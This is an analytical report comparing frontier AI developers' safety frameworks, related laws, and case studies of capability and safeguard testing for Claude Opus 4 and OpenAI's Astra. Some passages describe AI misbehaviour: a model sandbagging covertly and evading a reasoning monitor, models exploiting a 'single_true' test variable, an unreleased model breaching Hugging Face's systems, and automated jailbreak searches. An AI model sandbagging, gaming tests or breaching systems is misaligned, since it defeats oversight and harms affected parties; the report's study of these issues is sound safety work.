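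As in 2023, leadership can reject the group's advice, and the board can reverse leadership's decision. Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, also appoints the group's members. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for each major deployment, including the deciding factors. Such a record would show whether a test affected the decision.

The framework is overdue for an update, since OpenAI said in April 2025 that it expected to revise the text before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, after finding early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold and said its safeguards sufficiently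 minimized the risk. By early December, it had still not published a new version of the framework.

News coverage made the change sound further along than it was. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the rewrite was under way and that most of the framework dated from December 2023. The advisory group and its relationship to leadership do date from then, but OpenAI substantially revised the thresholds and safeguard rules in 2025.

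OpenAI has also been adding rules outside the framework. Its August post required staff to pause certain AI activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious monitoring alert is false. This is one of the few published rules with both a clear trigger and a deadline. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. At that point, OpenAI was still working on a framework to put these practices in writing. Until it finishes, readers have to combine the 2025 text with several later posts to find out which rules apply.

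### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's rules have become firmer over the same period. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is still organised around Critical Capability Levels, but DeepMind has added a formal approval step before release since its first framework.

The process starts with early warning evaluations, each of which has an alert threshold. A score above the threshold means that the model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests, not that it has already reached one.

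If a model reaches a critical level, its developers write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for the intended use. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, DeepMind can't deploy a model broadly until an internal governance body has reviewed and approved a documented safety case. Since version 3.0 of its policy, published in September 2025, DeepMind has also required a review before large-scale internal use of models that reach certain levels in machine-learning research.

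Google DeepMind (2025) said its assessments would explicitly determine whether a model's risks were acceptable. Without this step, a company can run many tests and never state a conclusion. Stating one at least makes someone responsible for it, but the company still decides what level of risk is acceptable.

In April 2026 DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains, alongside the critical ones. It also merged its treatments of misalignment and machine-learning research and added a section on governance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter commentary, welcomes the new levels and a stricter security standard, but calls the governance section "thin" and criticises DeepMind's continued reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

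### The decisions side by side

The table lists the main decisions in the three policies. "Evidence" means the kinds of evidence that the company has said it will consider.

| Company | Decision | Rule | Evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether to continue developing or deploying models | Explain whether the benefits justify the risks | Capability and alignment evaluations, effectiveness of safeguards, other relevant factors | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and the Trust too |
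| Anthropic | Which safeguards to use against known chemical and biological weapons | Keep them at least as strong as ASL-3 | Red-teaming, bug bounties, threat intelligence | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic | Whether to use a significantly riskier model internally | Publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that it is riskier | The model's abilities and tendencies | Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions |
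| OpenAI | Whether to release a High model | Safeguards must sufficiently minimize the risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, other companies' models | Leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse |
| OpenAI | Whether to use a model internally at scale if it is High in cybersecurity | Safeguards against misalignment must meet the High standard | Tests of autonomy, alignment, monitoring and containment | As above |
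| OpenAI | Whether to keep developing a Critical model | Halt until adequate safeguards are specified | Automated tests, deep dives if the group requests them | As above |
| OpenAI | Whether to limit access to trusted users | Optional, as one way to reduce risk | Identity checks, signs of abuse as access widens | As above |
| Google DeepMind | Whether to release a model at a critical level | Approve a safety case first | Early warning evaluations, the safety case | Internal governance body |
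| Google DeepMind | Whether to use a model internally at scale if it reaches certain research levels | Review a safety case first | Early warning evaluations, the safety case | Internal governance body |

None of these rules includes a test score at which the decision would change. OpenAI and DeepMind set cutoff scores for their early tests, but these trigger a closer look rather than a release decision, and people then weigh the evidence. An outsider with every test result for a new model could probably guess which threshold the company would consider relevant, but could not work out from the rules whether the company would release it.

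The companies have also written much more about whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards than about the choices that follow. Anthropic's policy allows it to exempt trusted users from its filters, for example, but doesn't include a test for deciding who qualifies or how broad their exemptions should be. Anthropic and OpenAI also don't specify in their frameworks when they would withdraw a released model. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working, it commits to checking the evidence and reviewing whether the safeguards are still sufficient.

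Some of this discretion is unavoidable, because real companies don't know the losses and the test accuracy, which were given in the invented release decision. But a company could publish a provisional score and promise to explain any departure from it. This would keep the flexibility and let outsiders check the company's decisions against the score.

### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

METR also lists frameworks from Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, and some of their 2025 versions contain plainer rules. Under its framework, Meta releases a model if its risk is moderate, limits it to a small research team if the risk is high, and stops developing it if the risk is critical. Microsoft uses benchmarks to pick out models for closer testing, gives the final decision to senior executives, and promises to pause development and deployment if it can't mitigate a risk sufficiently. Amazon promises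 not to deploy a model that exceeds its thresholds unless it has appropriate safeguards.

xAI went furthest by publishing numbers. Its August 2025 framework required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons, and to lie in less than half of the cases on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. Anyone with the results could check whether a model met these limits. They also show that a clear rule can be a weak one, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

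### How outsiders have scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the study of twelve frameworks mentioned earlier, comes from researchers linked to SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They graded each company's written framework on 65 criteria based on practice in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with Anthropic highest, followed by OpenAI at 33%.

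One of the study's governance criteria is whether a company has defined protocols for go/no-go decisions, meaning decisions on whether to proceed with a model. This is the closest the study comes to assessing whether tests affect decisions, but a protocol can specify who decides without specifying what findings would change the decision. OpenAI's framework, for example, names the advisers, the decision-maker and the body that can overrule them, but doesn't state what finding would make any of them decide against proceeding.

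On other criteria that address that gap more directly, the researchers found that companies almost never set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, and rarely specified the level of ability at which they would pause development. Without a risk limit, a company has no fixed standard to compare its test results with.

The scores measure companies' written policies, not their practices, so a careful company with a brief policy could score badly. The scores are also out of date for Anthropic and DeepMind, which have both since revised their frameworks. Anthropic's top score was for a policy containing the unconditional commitment that the company dropped in February 2026.

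### What the law requires

Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require many of the same developers to describe how they manage severe risks. The two American laws mainly require disclosure, while the European rules also require a decision.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the developer assesses that risk, and how it reviews the assessments and its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of how it assesses the risks from internal use.

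SB 53 lets the state seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own published framework, but it doesn't prescribe particular tests or forbid a company to release a model that does badly on one. The threat of penalties makes companies' promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less and to write vague rules that are harder to break.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's, so it now mainly requires developers to publish their safety practices, follow them and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

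The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce the risks. Companies can sign the accompanying Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must test for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must decide whether each risk is acceptable under criteria they write themselves in advance, and may proceed with the model only if it is. They also send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office.

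OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with the Californian and European rules. If the remaining risk from a model is above acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy it without further measures that reduce the risk sufficiently. If the risk is acceptable, the company must document why, and include the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. Listing those conditions is valuable because it makes the company think about which later evidence should reopen the decision.

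The document also covers much smaller disasters than the older Preparedness Framework does. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the biological thresholds in the two documents are nearly identical, so the broader definition doesn't necessarily mean that a less capable model will trigger stronger safeguards. For manipulation, OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests before it.

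OpenAI's official framework under California's law is OpenAI (2026), not the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of the company's approach, but the legal duty to follow a published framework applies most directly to the newer document. The rule that OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model, for example, is in the voluntary Preparedness Framework, so breaking it would not necessarily break the law. Anthropic likewise addresses requirements such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

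## Capability thresholds and the finding "cannot rule out"

A company can conclude from capability tests that its model is below a threshold, above it, or not yet confirmed to be below it. If it finds the model is below the threshold, it can release the model with its usual protections. If the model is above, the company has to add whatever its framework requires at that level.

The frameworks differ on what to do when tests don't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's 2025 policy required it to strengthen its protections if a model reached a threshold, or if staff had not yet determined that it was far enough below. OpenAI's framework has no such rule, but the company promises to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

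Both companies have classified models as above a threshold as a precaution, because they couldn't show that the models were below it. This is why Anthropic first used its stronger protections, why OpenAI still rates its models High in biology, and why OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026.

"Cannot rule out" is a common finding because inexpensive tests can't show that a model is safe once it does well on them. Showing that a model is dangerous usually takes an uplift trial, which compares people who work with the model to people who work without it. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one such trial at Anthropic and none at the six other developers it covered. A model can therefore do too well on inexpensive tests to rule out danger long before anyone has run a trial that could show it is dangerous.

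### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which it had never used before. It released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the lighter standard that had covered all its earlier models. The threshold for ASL-3 resembled the lower weapons threshold in Anthropic's current policy, but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic focused its own testing on biology and relied on government partners for much of the other testing.

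Anthropic describes its most direct test in the system card for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% without Claude, 42% with Sonnet 4, and 63% with Opus 4. The uplift, which is the assisted score divided by the unassisted score, was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

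Anthropic's threat analysis had indicated that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below the lower cutoff, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the capability threshold. That seems right for such a small trial, because an average of 70% would have reached 2.8, and Anthropic reported a spread of 13 points either side of the 63%.

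No model could have reached the upper cutoff, because five times 25% is 125%. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a commentary on the release, points out this problem and quotes a reply, apparently from Anthropic, that the metric caps out in a slightly odd way and is only one of several. Anthropic's system card also gives an alternative cutoff of 0.8 "raw uplift". If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, no model could have reached it either. With these cutoffs, the trial could clear a model or fail to clear it, but it couldn't show that a model was dangerous.

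The other tests for the same threshold gave mixed results:

| Test | Cutoff | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in planning a biological weapon | 2.8 or less acceptable, 5 or more a significant added risk | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 63.5% | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
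| Questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Designing viral DNA that gets past screening by DNA suppliers | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
| Four sets of laboratory biology questions | Human level on all four | Not reached | Reached on three |

On one of the virology tasks, Opus 4 scored above the level Anthropic had set for ruling a model in. On the weapons questions, it did slightly worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and scored well below the cutoff. The image questions were no longer informative, since even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts.

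Sonnet 4 wasn't clearly below every cutoff either. Both of its virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule was to evaluate further. Anthropic cleared it on the evidence as a whole, including Deloitte's judgement that it was similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, ask how exactly Anthropic reached its conclusion about Opus 4. The scores are good evidence that Opus 4 was more dangerous than Sonnet 4, but much weaker evidence that the threshold lay between them. Anthropic admitted that it wasn't sure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift.

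### Whether the results changed Anthropic's decision

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began implementing the standard before it had these results because it expected one of its next models to need it, although Sonnet 3.7 did not. Since the protections were nearly ready and the chance of danger was rising, Anthropic would probably have used them for Opus 4 unless the results had been clearly reassuring.

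Sonnet 4 is better evidence that the tests mattered. Anthropic ran the same tests on it at about the same time and had the same protections available, but chose not to apply them. If Sonnet 4 had scored as highly as Opus 4, Anthropic would presumably have applied them to it too. This evidence is limited because the uplift trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which was probably less capable than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic planned more testing but didn't expect it to change the decision.

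As a result of the decision, Anthropic deployed Opus 4 with classifiers that screen prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of weapons-related content. It also protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the company wasn't claiming to know that the model was risky, but "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out".

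Anthropic called the step provisional and said it might remove the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Fourteen months later, it was still using them on newer models. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known weapons and applies the same ASL-3 protections as for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. One would expect such a precaution to stay in place when each new model is more capable than the last, because by the time anyone could show that the old model was safe, the developer would be deciding how to protect its successor.

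Anthropic also had to rule out that Opus 4 needed the next level up, ASL-4. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the company announced Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4 even though its policy of May 2025 still didn't publicly define it. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked.

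The system card describes the ability in question, substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes, but calls the work on it preliminary. So Anthropic had something to test against, but it's still hard for an outsider to check whether a model is below a threshold that its developer hasn't finished defining.

### OpenAI's High rating in biology

OpenAI announced its precautions before it had a model that seemed to need them. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), the company said it expected upcoming models to reach High, its threshold for helping novices. It had already added early versions of the planned filters and monitoring to o3, which was still below that level. OpenAI acknowledged that its tests relied on assumptions about weapon-making that are hard to check, and said it wanted to act early because the stakes were high.

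OpenAI has treated leading models as High since mid-2025, and did so again for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 on what it called a precautionary basis. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the scores and cutoffs for the four tests OpenAI used. All four cover laboratory troubleshooting or the practical knowledge that scientists gain from doing experiments, which OpenAI thinks is one of the main things holding novices back.

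| Test | Cutoff | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322 virology questions, some with images | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| 108 questions on errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| 60 multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| 156 questions on errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the cutoff on three of the four tests. On the multiple-choice test, that result depends entirely on how OpenAI scores refusals. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, and OpenAI counted another 16 as correct that the model had refused or only partly answered. This gives an upper bound on what the model knows, which is sensible when the worst mistake would be to clear a dangerous model. But a model can then score higher simply because its developer trained it to refuse more often.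 OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in some of Astra's reported scores to this kind of training.

OpenAI also thinks that the multiple-choice test and the test on unpublished protocols may be saturated, and is considering retiring both. That would leave two tests with opposite results. OpenAI understandably wouldn't clear Astra on this evidence, but the evidence also doesn't establish that Astra could help a novice make a weapon.

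The conclusion a company draws from the virology questions also depends heavily on where it puts the cutoff. The questions come from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and Anthropic used them for Opus 4. Anthropic set its cutoff at the experts' average score of 22.1%, while OpenAI set its own at 31%, its estimate of an 80th-percentile expert's score. A model that scored 25% would have been above Anthropic's cutoff and below OpenAI's. Neither company based its cutoff on a measurement of how much a model with that score would help someone in a laboratory.

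### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed the tasks.

This is much closer to the threat than a written plan or a multiple-choice question, and both companies had accepted that such evidence might change their decisions. Anthropic had said it might lift its protections, and OpenAI still says that laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion" about its High rating. A result like this could have supported lighter safeguards for the models in the trial. It could also have given the companies more reason to doubt their question-based tests, on which models had been outscoring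 experts for some time.

The study couldn't have affected the original decisions, because it came out nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3. It also couldn't rule out risk from the models that the companies were releasing by then, because they were more capable than those the novices had used.

The absence of a significant difference is also weaker evidence than it may sound. Suppose researchers split 153 people evenly into two groups, and 10% of those without AI help would succeed. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if AI help raised the success rate to about 27%. It could easily miss a doubling to 20%, which would matter a great deal if many people were trying to make a weapon.

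If the trial had found a large benefit, little would have changed immediately at Anthropic and OpenAI, which were already treating their best models as dangerous. That result would have mattered more to a developer without such protections. The null result could have changed the two companies' classifications, but both kept them, which was reasonable given how far the models had advanced. This suggests that a slow trial can rarely overturn a precautionary classification unless researchers can repeat it on current models.

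### Ruling out help with novel weapons

The companies already assume that their best models can help with known biological weapons, so the open question is whether a model can help experts create new ones. The companies still report that their models are below that threshold, as Anthropic did for Opus 5 in July 2026. It is less clear that their tests would catch a sudden jump in ability.

Building a new pathogen designed by a model would be unsafe, so OpenAI tested Astra on four harmless prediction tasks based on laboratory data. One task was to predict how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble, and another was to predict which mutations would appear as bacteria-infecting viruses evolved. Astra missed the cutoff on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it was below the Critical level.

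OpenAI calls the cutoffs preliminary and says they were hard to set for the three newest tasks. It based those three cutoffs partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It was also retiring two earlier tests. In one of them, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some versions of the model worked this out from a variable in the test software with "single_true" in its name.

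Astra's scores on two of the four current tasks were almost identical to those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the gene-therapy virus task, Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529, against a cutoff of 0.600. On a task about which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals, the standard versions of Astra and Sol scored 0.42 and 0.43, against a cutoff of 0.75. SecureBio, which tested Astra independently, found that it was the first model to produce designable proteins within the limits of one of SecureBio's tasks. Astra may therefore have improved at biological design in ways that OpenAI's four tasks don't measure. If so, a larger improvement could also go undetected.

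A gradual rise in capability can be just as hard to spot. In 2025, Anthropic gave Opus 4 a set of creative biology questions with no clear cutoff score. Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41, which Anthropic counted as weak evidence that ability had not risen much. It did not treat the result as a strong reason to rule out ASL-4, warning that a series of small gains could carry models past an important threshold without any single gain looking alarming.

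Rule-out tests also work only if the model performs as well as it can. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide what it was doing. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. This makes every finding that Astra is below a threshold somewhat less certain, although most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to misbehave, and it doesn't show that Astra underperformed on the biology tests.

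### Astra in August 2026

The clearest published case of test results changing a company's decisions comes from cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal tests.

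A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, of all severity levels in many critical systems that are hardened, meaning they have extra defences against attack. The model must do this without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

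OpenAI acted before it knew whether Astra met either definition. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet satisfy stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. Eleven days later, a significant number of jobs were still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

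The test results were only part of the reason for the disruption. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused some training because another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The effects of the two events are hard to separate completely. But OpenAI tied at least one change to the finding of 7 August: it extended monitoring from training and evaluation to every use of Astra with tools.

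On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and said in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

Confirming that Astra had reached the Critical level changed much less than the earlier finding that OpenAI couldn't rule it out. OpenAI had introduced the strictest controls in August, before it had confirmation. Under its framework, it must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but by the time it formally classified Astra as Critical, it had also declared the safeguards adequate. If OpenAI had waited for proof, staff would have spent most of August working with a Critical model under weaker controls.

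### Which evidence made Astra Critical

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which was OpenAI's most striking result but probably among the least important. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed it, and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested, so the benchmark is saturated.

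OpenAI also suspected that Astra remembered some of the flaws from its training. In one case, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different one from 2024. Even without this problem, ExploitBench couldn't show that a model can find unknown flaws, because the benchmark supplies them. Astra's perfect score therefore left open whether it had reached the Critical threshold, although a poor score would have been useful evidence that it hadn't.

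OpenAI therefore assembled a set of 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra managed to run its own code on the target much more often than Sol did, and with far less output. This made memory a poor explanation for its success. The set still consisted of known flaws, but in the most telling result, which was unplanned, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks.

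The expert assessments came closest to what the Critical definition describes. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer its research.

Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into an attack that broke out of the browser's protective sandbox. This took 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the test version lacked some of the public version's defences, and Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to find a flaw in a hardened operating system and use it to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

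These assessments were probably the main basis for the decision, since they tested for unknown flaws, used real hardened targets and excluded human help. But two targets may not count as "many" systems, and outside testing was less conclusive. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol, and found zero-days affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

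The difference may come from the setup. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and many helper agents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. The two groups may also have defined a hardened target differently. In any case, OpenAI had to judge whether a few impressive successes showed the broad ability that its definition requires.

The system card gives a cutoff for each of the main biology tests but none for the cyber tests, so outsiders can't tell what results would have led OpenAI to leave Astra at High. Still, the classification is more believable than a lower one would have been on the same evidence, because it committed OpenAI to extra safeguards and delay.

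### Why crossing a threshold didn't stop a release

The findings on Opus 4 and Astra changed the conditions of release, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI treated its capability threshold as a line beyond which it wouldn't release a model. Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The finding on Astra also delayed its release by several weeks, after which OpenAI released it with stronger monitoring and, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported, with limits on who could use its strongest cyber abilities.

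In June 2025, OpenAI said that its process for high-risk launches could involve delaying a release, limiting who can use a model or turning off certain features. Under such a process, the threshold determines whether the company needs strong safeguards, and the decision to release depends on whether those safeguards work.

Someone who thinks no available safeguard is good enough for a Critical model will see this as a serious weakness, and will regard a threshold that has never stopped a release as just a step in the release process. The published record can't settle whether a threshold has ever stopped a release, because companies write system cards for the models they release, and a company that abandoned a model after a bad result might never publish anything about it. If the safeguards are adequate, withholding the model would deprive people of its benefits for little gain in safety.

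A threshold is also more useful when the warning comes early. Anthropic began building its ASL-3 protections before it had a model that needed them, and OpenAI did the same in biology. With Astra, OpenAI could build on safeguards from earlier models, but it had less than four weeks between the first warning and the release to strengthen and test them for a level of cyber ability it had never dealt with.

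## Whether safeguards suffice and who gets access

Once a developer accepts that a model would be dangerous without safeguards, it has to find out how dangerous the model is with them and decide who can use it. The methods for testing safeguards are still new. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) calls safeguards against severe risks "nascent" and documents their known limitations.

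### What the tests of safeguards measure

OpenAI protects Astra with several layers of safeguards. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests. A classifier, which is an AI system that sorts text into categories, picks out conversations about biology or hacking, and a second system reads those conversations and blocks answers that are too dangerous. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that keep asking for dangerous help. A test may cover one layer or all of them, so the same model can get very different scores.

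The most familiar measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests a model turns down. Testers make the requests harder to refuse with jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. In Astra's system card, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Part of that gap arises because AI systems wrote the jailbreaks to target earlier GPT models, so those models were likely to do badly. OpenAI had also used AI attackers to train Astra. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise their style, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. The system card gives only the combined score, but Astra must have refused at least 83% of the unfamiliar half, even if it refused every prompt in the other half. That is still much better than GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score. OpenAI ran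 this test with the classifiers off, so it covers only one layer of the safeguards.

A refusal rate for single prompts doesn't measure how well a model would resist a persistent attacker. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working on Astra, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance would be over 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, since similar prompts tend to fail together, and the developer may ban the account before the tenth attempt. OpenAI therefore ran a harder test in which attackers converse with the model and adapt to its answers. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt up to a set number. Astra again did better than earlier models.

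Expert red-teamers look for attacks that a fixed set of prompts doesn't contain. Four private organisations tried to jailbreak Astra, and OpenAI let them see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. To count as serious, a jailbreak had to get the model to do things that OpenAI's rules forbid, and OpenAI also checked how much of its skill the model kept when jailbroken. None of the four found a jailbreak that met the criteria.

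OpenAI's own automated search was more successful. With access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, it found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws). These findings led OpenAI to add protections, although they may not have affected the decision to release the model. The search also shows how much a finding of no jailbreaks depends on the testers' access and effort. One part of the search used computing equivalent to about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, not counting the computing used by the attacking systems.

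Bug bounties extend safeguard testing past release by paying outsiders who report ways around the safeguards. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounties for outputs related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. FAR.AI has found that companies listen to reports but dispute how serious they are, set their own deadlines for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. A bounty can therefore produce good evidence that the company has not committed to act on.

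### The cost of wrongful blocks

Testers also need to measure how often safeguards block legitimate work, because a model that refused everything would stop every harmful request. SecureBio found that Astra's safeguards stopped 82.9% of the biology requests it thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But they blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

Those few percentage points matter a great deal if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 biology requests are harmful. At SecureBio's rates, Astra's safeguards would stop about eight of them and GPT-5.6 Sol's about seven, but Astra's would also block about 4,700 harmless requests, compared with 1,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Stopping one more harmful request is worth blocking about 3,700 more harmless ones if that request might have led to a biological attack, but not if most of the requests on SecureBio's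 list would do little damage. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it noted that the answers that get through can differ substantially in risk.

Anthropic makes a similar tradeoff deliberately. In a post about making its Claude Fable 5 model available again, it describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk hacking requests that its classifiers block to be surer of catching dangerous ones. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Tests could inform the size of the margin quite precisely, since a company can measure both kinds of error at each setting, but the post gives neither error rate.

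### What score would have stopped Astra's release

OpenAI may have internal pass marks for its safeguards, but neither its framework nor the system card specifies what refusal rate would have been too low for Astra. OpenAI describes the card's safeguards section as a summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the advisory group's recommendation and leadership's decision that the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI considers some details in the full report unsuitable for publication, including some that might help attackers.

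The scores of other models give a partial answer:

| Model | Cyber jailbreaks refused | Severe biology jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 73.0% |

OpenAI released all five. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out on 22 September 2026, less than three weeks after Astra, and OpenAI rated both High in cybersecurity, one level below Astra. OpenAI was evidently willing to release a High model with a refusal rate of 79.8%, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have released a Critical model with the same rate.

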